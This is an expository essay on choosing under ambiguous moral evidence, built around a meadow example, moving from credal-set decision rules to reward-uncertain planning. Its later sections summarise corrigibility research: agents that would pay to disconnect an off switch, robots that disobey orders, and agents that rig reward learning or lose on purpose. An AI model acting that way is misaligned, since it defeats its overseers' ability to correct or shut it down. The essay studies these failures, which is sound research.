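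The economist Klaus Nehring defends this kind of behaviour in a comment on the debate about ambiguity. He argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, and that robust choice depends on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. The meadow example gives this view some support. If the residents were bargaining and the agent keeps the meadow anyway, the road increases what the community loses, and a person might reasonably care about a missed opportunity of that size.

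But the fence does not help secure the opportunity, and whoever controls the list of proposals can influence the result. A resident who wants delay could suggest a road that she expects the agent to reject. An agent that learns from people with their own interests has to be as suspicious of additions to the menu as it is of their reports.

### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think credal sets are irrational because they lead to trouble in sequences of choices. The best-known argument for this is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), although Peter Hammond gave a very similar example in 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

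Elga imagines two bets on a claim H, offered one right after the other. With Bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. With Bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know about both bets in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion about H does not change in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

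If you have a single probability for H, you accept bet A when it is below 0.6 and bet B when it is above 0.4, so you always accept at least one. But if your probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for credal sets then permit you to refuse each bet as it is offered.

The meadow agent can make the same mistake after hearing "keep". Suppose it can take on two extra projects. One is worth −10 if K is true and 15 if O is true, and the other is worth 15 if K is true and −10 if O is true. On the literal, noise and contrary models, the first project has expected values of −7.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the second has expected values of 12.5, 2.5 and −2.5. A Gamma-maximin agent that judges each project alone refuses both and gives up the certain gain of 5 from taking them together.

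Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. Under the midpoint rule, you bet as if your probability were the middle of your range, which here is 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga argues that if your evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is also too vague to justify that price.

On another proposal, acting narrows your range of probabilities. If you refuse bet A, you drop every probability below 0.6, so you accept bet B. Elga objects that this changes your opinion without evidence. If you aren't sure whether it will rain, putting on a poncho should not convince you that it will.

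You might instead keep your opinion unchanged and plan to accept B whenever you refuse A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She considers B after refusing A in one situation, and is offered only B in another. B has the same possible gains and losses in both, so she can't be rationally required to accept it in one and free to refuse it in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, Elga sees no more reason for a rule against breaking them than for a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the idea that two refusals can each be rational while the sequence is not.

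Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that one rule escapes the argument. A Gamma-maximin agent with foresight knows that if it accepts bet A, it will also accept bet B, because holding both guarantees $5 while holding A alone could lose $10. It also knows that if it refuses A, it will refuse B, so it accepts both bets. Sally's case is no objection, because this agent's attitude to B depends on what it already holds and not on what it has refused.

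Elga adds that the same rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2004. In the meadow example, the agent accepts both projects because it looks ahead, and for the same reason it would pay not to hear the report.

Several philosophers reject Elga's conclusion. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga did not establish it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, find his assumptions too strong and argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept rules under which refusing both bets is permitted but not required. They also note that Elga's reasoning, if valid, would seem to show that no two goods are ever incomparable.

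Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational agent might refuse both, since he saw no duty to use the same distribution in two separate decisions. His view is hard to believe when the decisions come seconds apart and the agent knows about both. It is easier to believe when a public body makes the two decisions years apart, though the gap also gives it time to learn something new.

Even if Elga is right, his argument does little to help the meadow agent choose its weights. He claims only that a rational agent has some precise probability function, and allows that the same evidence might permit several. Two agents whose different weights lead them to opposite decisions about the meadow would both meet this requirement, and neither would have a better reason for its weights than before.

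### A dispute among economists

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue more broadly against ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. They propose that a choice is rational if the person would stand by it after seeing a full analysis. They then try to show that people with these preferences should be embarrassed by how they behave over time. Their criticism does not cover minimax regret, but the abandoned plan in the meadow example shows that minimax regret has related problems.

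One version of Ellsberg's experiment uses a single urn of 120 balls, with 40 black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. Each winning bet pays 10. People often choose the known odds, as a Gamma-maximin agent would. They prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

In the two-stage version, a person first decides whether to pay 3 for a bet that wins 10 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow, and if it is not, she bets on black or red. Her best plan is to pay and then bet on red, which has a lowest expected value of about 3.67. Her best plan without paying is to bet on black, which is worth about 3.33. If the price were 4, she would not pay, and would bet on black.

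Suppose she keeps to her plan. When she chooses a colour, she has already either paid or not, and she knows that the ball isn't yellow. Yet she bets on red if she paid and on black if she didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the error of letting money already spent affect a decision about the future. She could reply that once she had paid for the yellow prize, adding a bet on red was safer than adding one on black, but she can no longer win that prize.

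Al-Najjar and Weinstein see two possibilities if she doesn't keep to her plan. She may be naive and fail to foresee her change of mind, in which case she can end up with less than another plan would have given her, whatever the colour of the ball. A naive meadow agent listens to the report, intending to keep the meadow, and then puts up the fence, which is worth 4 on every model when it could have had 5 on every model. Or she may be sophisticated, foresee the change and refuse information to prevent it.

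Siniscalchi replied to the published version of this critique in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009). He agrees that naive choice is irrational, but he defends sophisticated choice. On his account, an agent that refuses information is trading the value of information against the value of commitment. The meadow example separates the two. If the agent could hear the report and bind itself to a plan, the best plan would guarantee 5, the same as without a report, so the information would neither help nor harm it. The 1 it would give up to avoid the report therefore reflects only the value of preventing its later choice.

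Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They accept that people have good reasons to limit their own future choices when they face an opponent or a craving for cigarettes. But they argue that an agent creates its own model of the world, and should change the model if it makes the agent want to avoid evidence. Siniscalchi answers that someone may look carefully at her preferences, including their inconsistency over time, and still endorse them, in which case a critic who calls them embarrassing is only reporting his own taste.

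Neither side settles the matter for moral evidence. Changing the model would mean adopting weights, and the report gives the meadow agent no basis for any. The critics themselves grant in *Rejoinder* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. But Siniscalchi's defence concerns whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Residents who learn that a public agent would pay to avoid hearing from them have a different kind of complaint, since people usually think they are owed a hearing about their own meadow.

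Siniscalchi also explains why the problem is so persistent. Three properties are attractive, and a theory can fully have only two of them:

- It can represent any attitude to ambiguity.
- It is consequentialist, which here means only that a choice depends on what can still happen and not on outcomes already ruled out.
- It is dynamically consistent, so the agent carries out the plan it judged best.

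Sophisticated choice gives up dynamic consistency. The repairs below restore it by giving up one of the others.

### Rectangular sets

One repair is to restrict which credal sets an agent may have. In the theory that Epstein and Schneider use for learning under ambiguity, after every possible history the agent has a set of probabilities for the next observation. The agent works backwards, taking the worst case at each step. This is equivalent to using one large set from the beginning, as long as that set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the step-by-step probabilities.

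The meadow set is not rectangular because each of its distributions has either the literal posterior after both reports or the contrary posterior after both. To make it rectangular, the agent has to add one distribution with the literal posterior after "keep" and the contrary one after "open", and another with the opposite combination. Averaging over the two reports, as before, gives K an initial probability of 0.8 under one added distribution and 0.2 under the other.

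The initial probability of K therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Before any report, the lowest values of keeping and opening are now 2, while waiting is worth 4. The agent puts up the fence at once and leaves it up whatever it hears. Its choices are consistent, and it has no reason to give anything up to avoid the report, because it expects 4 either way.

This removes the conflict by making the agent as cautious at the start as it would have been later. The added distributions also have no independent justification. On one of them, people mean what they say when they say "keep" and the opposite when they say "open", so K is probable whichever they say, even though the agent had no reason to favour K before the report and has not been given one since.

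The amount of stretching depends on which reports the agent expects. If it expects none, the set with K at 0.5 is already rectangular and the agent keeps the meadow. If it expects two reports governed by the same model, the initial range becomes roughly 0.16 to 0.84. But an agent's starting opinion about a meadow should not depend on how many reports it expects.

### Resolute choice

A resolute agent forms the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when it would choose differently if it started over. Elga notes that defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, appeal to cases in which people who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. The meadow is such a case. A resolute Gamma-maximin agent keeps the meadow after either report and gets 5 on every model, while one that reconsiders gets 4.

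Elga finds the objection from the philosopher Michael Bratman convincing. It adapts a complaint about moral theories that tell people to follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Once the agent has heard "open", it does not obviously have a reason to follow its plan just because the plan was good beforehand. On the literal model, the probability of K has fallen to 0.1 and keeping the meadow is worth only 1.

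Resoluteness also makes the report useless. No plan can guarantee more than 5, because on the noise model the report doesn't help the agent choose. Keeping the meadow regardless of the report guarantees 5, while following the report yields less than 5 on the contrary model. The same is true of any set that includes a model on which reports point even slightly the wrong way. Before the report, opening the meadow regardless is just as good as keeping it regardless, so the agent may choose between them arbitrarily, and no report can then change that choice.

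A resolute agent that minimises regret does respond to the residents' report. It keeps the meadow after "keep" and waits after "open", which limits its largest regret to 3.5. But the opposite plan, which waits after "keep" and opens after "open", has the same largest regret. Residents who asked to open the meadow could fairly ask why their report counts for less than a report of "keep" would have.

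### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of probabilities, for research on AI alignment. Its update rule leads to the same acts as the best plan, without a separate commitment to that plan. After an observation, the agent records how much value was at stake in the outcomes that did not occur and adds that amount to the value of each act it is considering.

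Suppose the agent's plan was to keep the meadow whatever the report, and it hears "keep". The update works as follows:

1. For each model, the agent keeps the probabilities of K and O together with the report it heard. On the literal model, these are 0.45 and 0.05. Bayes' rule would divide them by 0.5 so that they add up to 1, but the agent does not do this yet.
2. For each model, it calculates what the plan would have contributed if the report had been "open". On the literal model, "open" had a probability of 0.5 and keeping the meadow would then have been worth 1, which contributes 0.5. The contributions on the noise and contrary models are 2.5 and 3.5.
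3. For each act, it adds this contribution to half of the act's value after "keep", because "keep" also had a probability of 0.5.
4. It chooses the act whose lowest total is highest.

| Act after "keep" | Literal | Noise | Contrary | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 | 5 |
| Open | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 | 1 |
| Wait | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 | 2.5 |

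The agent keeps the meadow, as it planned. Under ordinary model-by-model updating, the worst case for keeping was the contrary model, at 3. Here the agent also counts what it stood to gain on that model if the report had been "open", and this balances the low value. The agent is still ranking complete plans by the values they had before the report, so its ranking can't change. For the same reason, the agent never gains by avoiding free evidence.

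The rule then rescales the totals so that an act always worth 0 scores 0 and one always worth 10 scores 10. If the report is "keep", it subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, which gives 9 for keeping, 1 for opening and 4 for waiting, the same values as on the literal model. If the report is "open", rescaling gives 7, 3 and 4, the same values as on the contrary model. An agent that planned to keep the meadow therefore behaves as if it trusted people who say "keep" and thought people who say "open" were bargaining.

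Another consistent rule has a similar effect. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff in which an agent discards the distributions that would make it abandon its plan. In the meadow, the agent would drop the contrary model after "keep" and the literal model after "open". If it had planned to open the meadow, it would do the reverse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this distorting one's beliefs. Siniscalchi replies that giving up consequentialism means letting past plans influence later preferences, though he shares some of their misgivings about giving it up.

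The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the original models and makes the influence of the plan explicit, but the same basic objection applies. Once the agent has heard "keep", what would have happened after "open" seems irrelevant. The rule also works only if the agent started with a good plan. If it had planned to wait after "open", that part of the plan would contribute 2 on every model, and the lowest totals after "keep" would be 3.5 for keeping, 2.5 for opening and 4 for waiting. The agent would then wait after both reports, consistently following a plan worth 4.

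The case for counting the other outcome is much stronger when that outcome happens somewhere else. Suppose the agent manages a hundred meadows, the same model applies to every community, and half the communities say "keep" and half say "open". Keeping every meadow is worth 50 × 9 + 50 × 1 = 500 on the literal model, 500 on the noise model, and 50 × 3 + 50 × 7 = 500 on the contrary model. Fencing them all is worth 400. A Gamma-maximin agent that considers the meadows together would keep them all, even after hearing every report, whereas one that considers them separately would fence them all. An agent with only one meadow has no others to count, and the residents whose report it discounts get nothing from the value it might have secured if they had said something else.

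## Agents that plan, ask questions and accept correction

So far, the meadow agent has chosen a single act. Many agents act repeatedly, and what they do now changes what they can do later. A reward-uncertain agent plans without knowing its reward function and treats some of its observations as evidence about that function. It may also be able to ask questions, and people may tell it to stop.

### Planning against a set of reward functions

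Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, each of which has a set of states and a set of actions. The process specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what reward the agent gets for each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total of its discounted rewards.

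The meadow example fits this form, with each step a season and a discount factor of 0.9. While the meadow is intact, the agent can keep it, fence it off or open it, and once open it stays open. Each season, keeping the meadow earns 1 if K is true and 0 if O is true, an open meadow earns 0 if K is true and 1 if O is true, and the fence earns 0.4 either way. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the discounted rewards add up to the earlier values of 10, 10 and 4 for an agent that never changes its mind.

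After the report "keep", each interpretation model gives a posterior over the two reward functions. If the agent won't learn anything more, it can replace each posterior with an average reward function, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. On the literal model, the average reward per season is 0.9 for keeping the meadow and 0.1 for having it open. Both averages are 0.5 on the noise model, and they are 0.3 and 0.7 respectively on the contrary model.

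An agent that also doubts its prior gets a set of reward functions from each model. If the prior of K could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the posterior is between 0.86 and 0.93 on the literal model, 0.4 and 0.6 on the noise model, and 0.22 and 0.39 on the contrary model. The agent plans against the union of these sets. This small extra doubt raises the largest regret from 4 to 5.6 for keeping the meadow, but only from 5 to 5.3 for waiting. An agent that minimises its largest regret and can't randomise now puts up the fence.

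Filling in the gaps between the union's three parts does not change the regrets. The difference in value between two policies is linear in the rewards, and a policy's regret is the largest of these differences, so regret is convex in the rewards. A policy's regret under an average of two reward functions is therefore no higher than the larger of its regrets under each. For example, averaging the literal and contrary rewards makes keeping the meadow worth 6 and opening it worth 4, so keeping it has no regret. The agent can therefore plan against the convex hull, which is easier to describe. It should still update the original models separately, because averaging them can make independent reports look dependent.

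### Finding the policy with the smallest regret

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) showed how to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies, which count how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Keeping the meadow permanently has a frequency of 10 for keeping. Fencing it for one season and then keeping it has a frequency of 1 for the fence and 9 for keeping, so it is worth 1 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5 on the literal model.

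If f and g are the visitation frequencies of two policies, r is a reward function, and r · f means multiplying each reward by its frequency and adding the results, the earlier formula for regret becomes:

regret(f under r) = [max over g of r · g] − r · f

There are infinitely many combinations of r and g to check, so Regan and Boutilier alternate between two smaller problems:

1. The master problem finds the policy with the smallest largest regret against a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy.
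2. The adversary's subproblem searches the whole set for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the master problem allowed for, the pair joins the list and the process repeats. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

For the meadow with a fixed prior of 0.5, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Policy from the master problem | Regret against the list | Largest regret over the whole set | Pair added to the list |
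|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep (an arbitrary start) | 0 | 4 | Contrary model, open |
| 2 | Open | 0 | 8 | Literal model, keep |
| 3 | Keep with probability 2/3, otherwise open | 2.67 | 2.67 | None |

The answer is the same random choice that minimised regret earlier, and it never uses the fence.

The master problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The subproblem is much slower because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier sped it up by letting these variables take fractional values, which changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

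Oh and Kim make the exact calculation faster by first listing the policies that are best under some feasible reward function. These are roughly the E-admissible policies, and the agent never needs to mix in any others. Each policy is best in its own region of reward functions, and the algorithm moves from one region to its neighbours until it has found every such policy. In their experiments, this was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but there can be very many of these policies.

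Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve a Markov decision process, works backwards and solves each step separately. If it were applied to regret, it would let the adversary use a different reward function at each step. For example, an agent that keeps the meadow for one season and then opens it for another falls short, ignoring the discount, by 0.8 on the literal model, all in the second season, and by 0.4 on the contrary model, all in the first. A step-by-step calculation would add these to get 1.2, but no single interpretation model produces that shortfall.

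Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give a recursive formula for regret and argue that dynamic programming is exact if the uncertainties at different steps are independent. The meadow does not meet this condition because the same interpretation model applies in every season. For such cases, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change its choice only every n steps. Increasing n makes the result more accurate but the computation longer.

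### Choosing what to ask

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide which questions to ask. Their agent starts with a lower and an upper bound on every reward. It asks whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its bounds, so either answer halves the range. To choose the reward, it multiplies the width of each range by how often its own policy, or the adversary's rival policy, collects that reward. It asks about the reward with the largest product, since asking about one that neither policy collects can't reduce the regret.

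They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. On average, the agent had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It could stop while the ranges still had about 68% of their original total width, so most of its uncertainty was left unresolved. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total width to about 16%, but lowered regret more slowly.

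In a larger test, the agent had to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and Regan and Boutilier used the faster, approximate calculation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The questions covered 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% when the agent chose its policies and questions by maximin, the rule of maximising the lowest value.

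These agents take every answer as true, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. Taking every answer as true is itself an interpretation model, stricter than the literal model, which allows for some errors. Each answer can only shrink the set of feasible rewards, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret never rises.

With several interpretation models, more answers can increase regret. Suppose a second resident also says "keep" and the same model applies to both reports. The posterior of K becomes 0.988 on the literal model and 0.155 on the contrary model. The largest regret of keeping the meadow rises from 4 to 6.9, while that of waiting rises only to 5.9. An agent that minimises its largest regret and can't randomise therefore keeps the meadow after one request to keep it, but fences it off and waits after two.

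A question about how people report would be more useful to this agent. Suppose fencing the meadow for one season gave the agent time to find out which interpretation model was right. Fencing first and then taking the best act would be worth 8.5 on the literal model, 4.9 on the noise model and 6.7 on the contrary model. The largest regret would be only 0.5, and this plan would rank above keeping, opening or fencing the meadow for good under both Gamma-maximin and minimax regret. But the agent needs a question that can distinguish the models, and there may not be one for a model and its mirror.

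### Caution with a single posterior

Other methods for reward-uncertain agents start with one interpretation model and apply caution to the posterior it produces. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what she wants, and not as its definition. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target while staying on dirt paths and off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind when she writes the reward function, so she says nothing about lava. Their interpretation model is:

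P(written reward given true reward) is proportional to exp(β × expected true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment)

If the training environment contains no lava, what Alice wrote is equally likely whether or not the true reward penalises lava. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and learns more about the rewards for grass and dirt.

The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case value across the sample. In simulations where the robot could recognise each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. All methods did worse when the terrain was first labelled by a classifier trained without examples of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution can make the robot avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it should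 use its uncertainty to ask the designer more questions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two forms of the worst case. One uses the same reward function for a whole route, and the other allows a different one at each step. Regan and Boutilier object that the second gives the adversary too much power, but it worked better here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it did better because their sample was small. With one reward function for the whole route, the sample has to include one that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. Their results also depended on where they set zero, much as Gamma-maximin depends on the zero points of K and O.

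Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning for the worst reward function makes agents too cautious. Their method, BROIL, combines a policy's average value over the posterior with its conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases:

score = λ × average value + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk

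With equal weights on the meadow models, the posterior of K after "keep" is 0.57. Suppose the agent looks at the worst third of cases. If it can't randomise, it keeps the meadow when λ is above 0.71 and otherwise puts up the fence. Under BROIL, which allows random policies, the agent would replace the fence with an even mix of keeping and opening, which is worth 5 whether K or O is true. It would keep the meadow outright only if λ were above 0.88.

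In one test of BROIL, a factory has to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines without knowing how much damage a delay might cause. An agent that considered only the average never replaced anything. Giving weight to the worst 1% of cases greatly reduced the risk and only slightly lowered the average value. BROIL solves these problems as linear programs, so it is much faster than exact minimax regret. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous problems in which the agent does not know how its actions change the environment.

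The methods differ most in what they assume about the evidence:

| Method | Evidence | What the agent optimises | Assumption about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier | Answers about single rewards | Largest regret over all feasible rewards | Every answer is true |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A reward function written by a designer | Lowest value over a sample of rewards | The written reward works well in the training environment, with errors governed by β |
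| Brown and colleagues | Demonstrations, or a prior alone | Average value combined with the worst cases | For demonstrations, the exponential rule with a fixed β |

None of them includes anything like the contrary model. Even the value of β can change what a cautious agent does. In another test by Brown and colleagues, the agent saw a demonstration that covered only part of a grid. With β at 10, one cautious policy departed from the demonstration in one place, because the model allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a larger β, it copied every demonstrated action.

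### The computational cost of learning with credal sets

An agent could also put credal sets inside its hypotheses about the world. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, has studied this in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes the outcome. Each arm ordinarily has a fixed probability distribution over outcomes. In a robust bandit problem, each hypothesis instead gives each arm a credal set, and in every round an adversary can pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for the chosen arm.

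The learner does not have to predict the adversary. It competes with an agent that knows the true hypothesis and picks the arm with the highest guaranteed value, V:

regret after T rounds = T × V − expected total reward

Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask when a computer can do this in a reasonable time. In the case they study, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and linear constraints link each arm to its possible average outcomes. Their learner summarizes what it has seen so far with an ellipsoid. It plays an arm with a good optimistic estimate until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T.

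The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total shortfall over 10,000 rounds is about 100, or 0.01 per round on average.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the arms form a general polytope, or if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex also describes the possible probabilities of a finite list of outcomes. In both cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would find it hard to pick the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. An efficient method already exists for problems with only a few arms, such as the meadow's three acts.

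These results are encouraging for agents that learn about the world with credal sets, but they don't apply directly to moral evidence. The learner knows how much reward each outcome brings, so it can tell when an arm is doing badly, whereas the meadow agent never finds out how good its act was.

### When a person signals stop

Corrections are also moral evidence. Suppose a machine is digging a drainage ditch beside the meadow, and a resident signals it to stop. Continuing is worth −5 if she is informed, perhaps because she has seen a nest in the machine's path, and 6 if she is mistaken. Stopping is worth 0 either way.

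| Act | Value if the signal is informed | Value if it is mistaken | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −5 | 6 | −5 | 5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A Gamma-maximin agent stops. An agent that minimises its largest regret continues, because wrongly continuing yields 5 less than the best choice and wrongly stopping yields 6 less. An agent with a single prior stops if its probability that the signal is informed is above 6/11 (about 0.55).

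Gamma-maximin does not always favour stopping. If a half-dug ditch would flood nearby houses, stopping might be worth −8 when the signal is mistaken. The lowest value of continuing is −5, and its largest regret is 5, compared with 14 for stopping, so both rules favour continuing. A designer who wants a machine to stop on request can't rely on a cautious rule alone, and also has to make sure that stopping is safe.

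Letting the agent check whether the resident is right can help. Suppose it can pause to find out, and that doing so lowers the value of the outcome by 1. Pausing is then worth −1 if she is informed and 5 if she is mistaken. In the original case, minimax regret now selects pausing, with a largest regret of 1, while Gamma-maximin still selects stopping. If stopping can cause a flood, both rules select pausing. But the agent has to be able to trust what it finds out, and the resident's second answer may need as much interpretation as her first.

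Randomising is much less attractive here than it was for the meadow. Stopping with probability 5/11 minimises the maximum regret, but few people would want an emergency stop that works less than half the time.

### The off-switch game and misspecified agents

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot learns something about the reward function from the person's choice. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that an agent that is unsure of its reward function can take being shut down as evidence that being off is better.

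The ditch example shows why this can work. Suppose that, before any signal, the agent thinks continuing is equally likely to be worth −5 or 6. Ignoring her signals and continuing has an expected value of 0.5. If the resident always signals when the plan is bad and never when it is good, obeying her has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its off switch connected.

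That reason can disappear if the agent has several models of the resident. Suppose she is either always right or always wrong. A Gamma-maximin agent stops if she signals, because she might be right, and also stops if she doesn't, because she might be wrong and the plan might be bad. It expects 0 with the switch connected and 0.5 without it, so it would give up to 0.5 to disconnect the switch. This is the same problem as giving up value to avoid hearing a report, but the result is more dangerous. An agent that minimises its largest regret continues whether or not she signals, so it doesn't need to disconnect the switch.

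Suppose the agent has a milder doubt, that the resident is either always right or signals at random. Obeying her is then worth 3 or 0.25, while ignoring her is worth 0.5 either way. The Gamma-maximin agent would still give up as much as 0.25 to disconnect the switch. The minimax-regret agent now leaves the switch connected, because its largest possible regret is 0.25 if it obeys her and 2.5 if it ignores her. With these values, a Gamma-maximin agent leaves the switch connected only if the resident is right at least 6/11 of the time on every model in its set.

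Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that has a single prior. At each step the robot receives an order from a person, which it can disobey, and it learns about the reward from her orders. They prove that if the robot has the right model of her, following its best estimate of her preferences is always at least as good as blind obedience. The best robot obeys blindly only if she is perfectly rational. The worse her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn from bad orders.

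But the robot's model of her may be wrong. A robot of this kind follows an order only if the order is best under at least one reward function that the robot considers. Suppose the council orders the meadow agent to put up the fence. The fence is not best on any weighting of K and O, so an agent that chose by its best estimate would refuse. If the council knew of a third possibility that the designer had left out, refusing could be a serious mistake.

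Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features in the model make it more obedient. They suggest erring on the side of a more complex model. A robot that adopts the reward function under which the person's orders are most probable should nearly always obey the first order. If it would refuse that order, its model may be missing something, and it should be more obedient.

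Carey (2017) is less optimistic about the same errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows cases in which mistakes in the set of possible reward functions remove the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command. In the ditch example, if the designer left out every reward function on which continuing is worth less than stopping, the machine would ignore the signal under all the decision rules. Carey argues for systems that still shut down under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* presents the disagreement as one over whether conditional obedience is a strength or a flaw.

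*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that too much uncertainty about rewards can make a system perform badly, so designers have to balance performance against confidence that they can shut it down.

Another approach gives correction priority over the rest of the calculation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward function can't meet a standard list of five corrigibility criteria in every problem of a class where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards. The paper proposes separate reward functions in a strict order, so the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. A machine that always obeyed the stop signal would no longer need an interpretation model to decide whether to stop, but it would also stop when stopping flooded the houses.

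### Agents that influence their own evidence

An agent that can disconnect its off switch can control some of its evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to score well on it. In the paper's main example, a child unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks a parent, and whatever the parent says becomes the child's reward function. The reward for success is 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

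If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects, on average, to learn. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have been better under either reward function.

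Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated agents on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. It remained undecided and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the mother's answer, which the paper takes as correct, it earned −0.1. An agent that went straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

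An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the average reward function doesn't change. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

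The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the agent is learning about a fact its actions can't change. For a reward function R, a history of actions and observations h, and a possible environment μ, this requires:

P(R given h) = sum over μ of P(R given μ) × P(μ given h)

The agent can affect which history it sees, but not which reward function goes with each environment. For instance, if the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled.

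An interpretation model can meet this condition if it accounts for the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the meadow agent asks a question so leading that everyone says "keep". The chance of hearing "keep" is then 1 whether K or O is true, so the posterior of K should stay at 0.5. An agent that still used the literal model would raise the posterior to 0.9 and could produce whatever evidence it liked.

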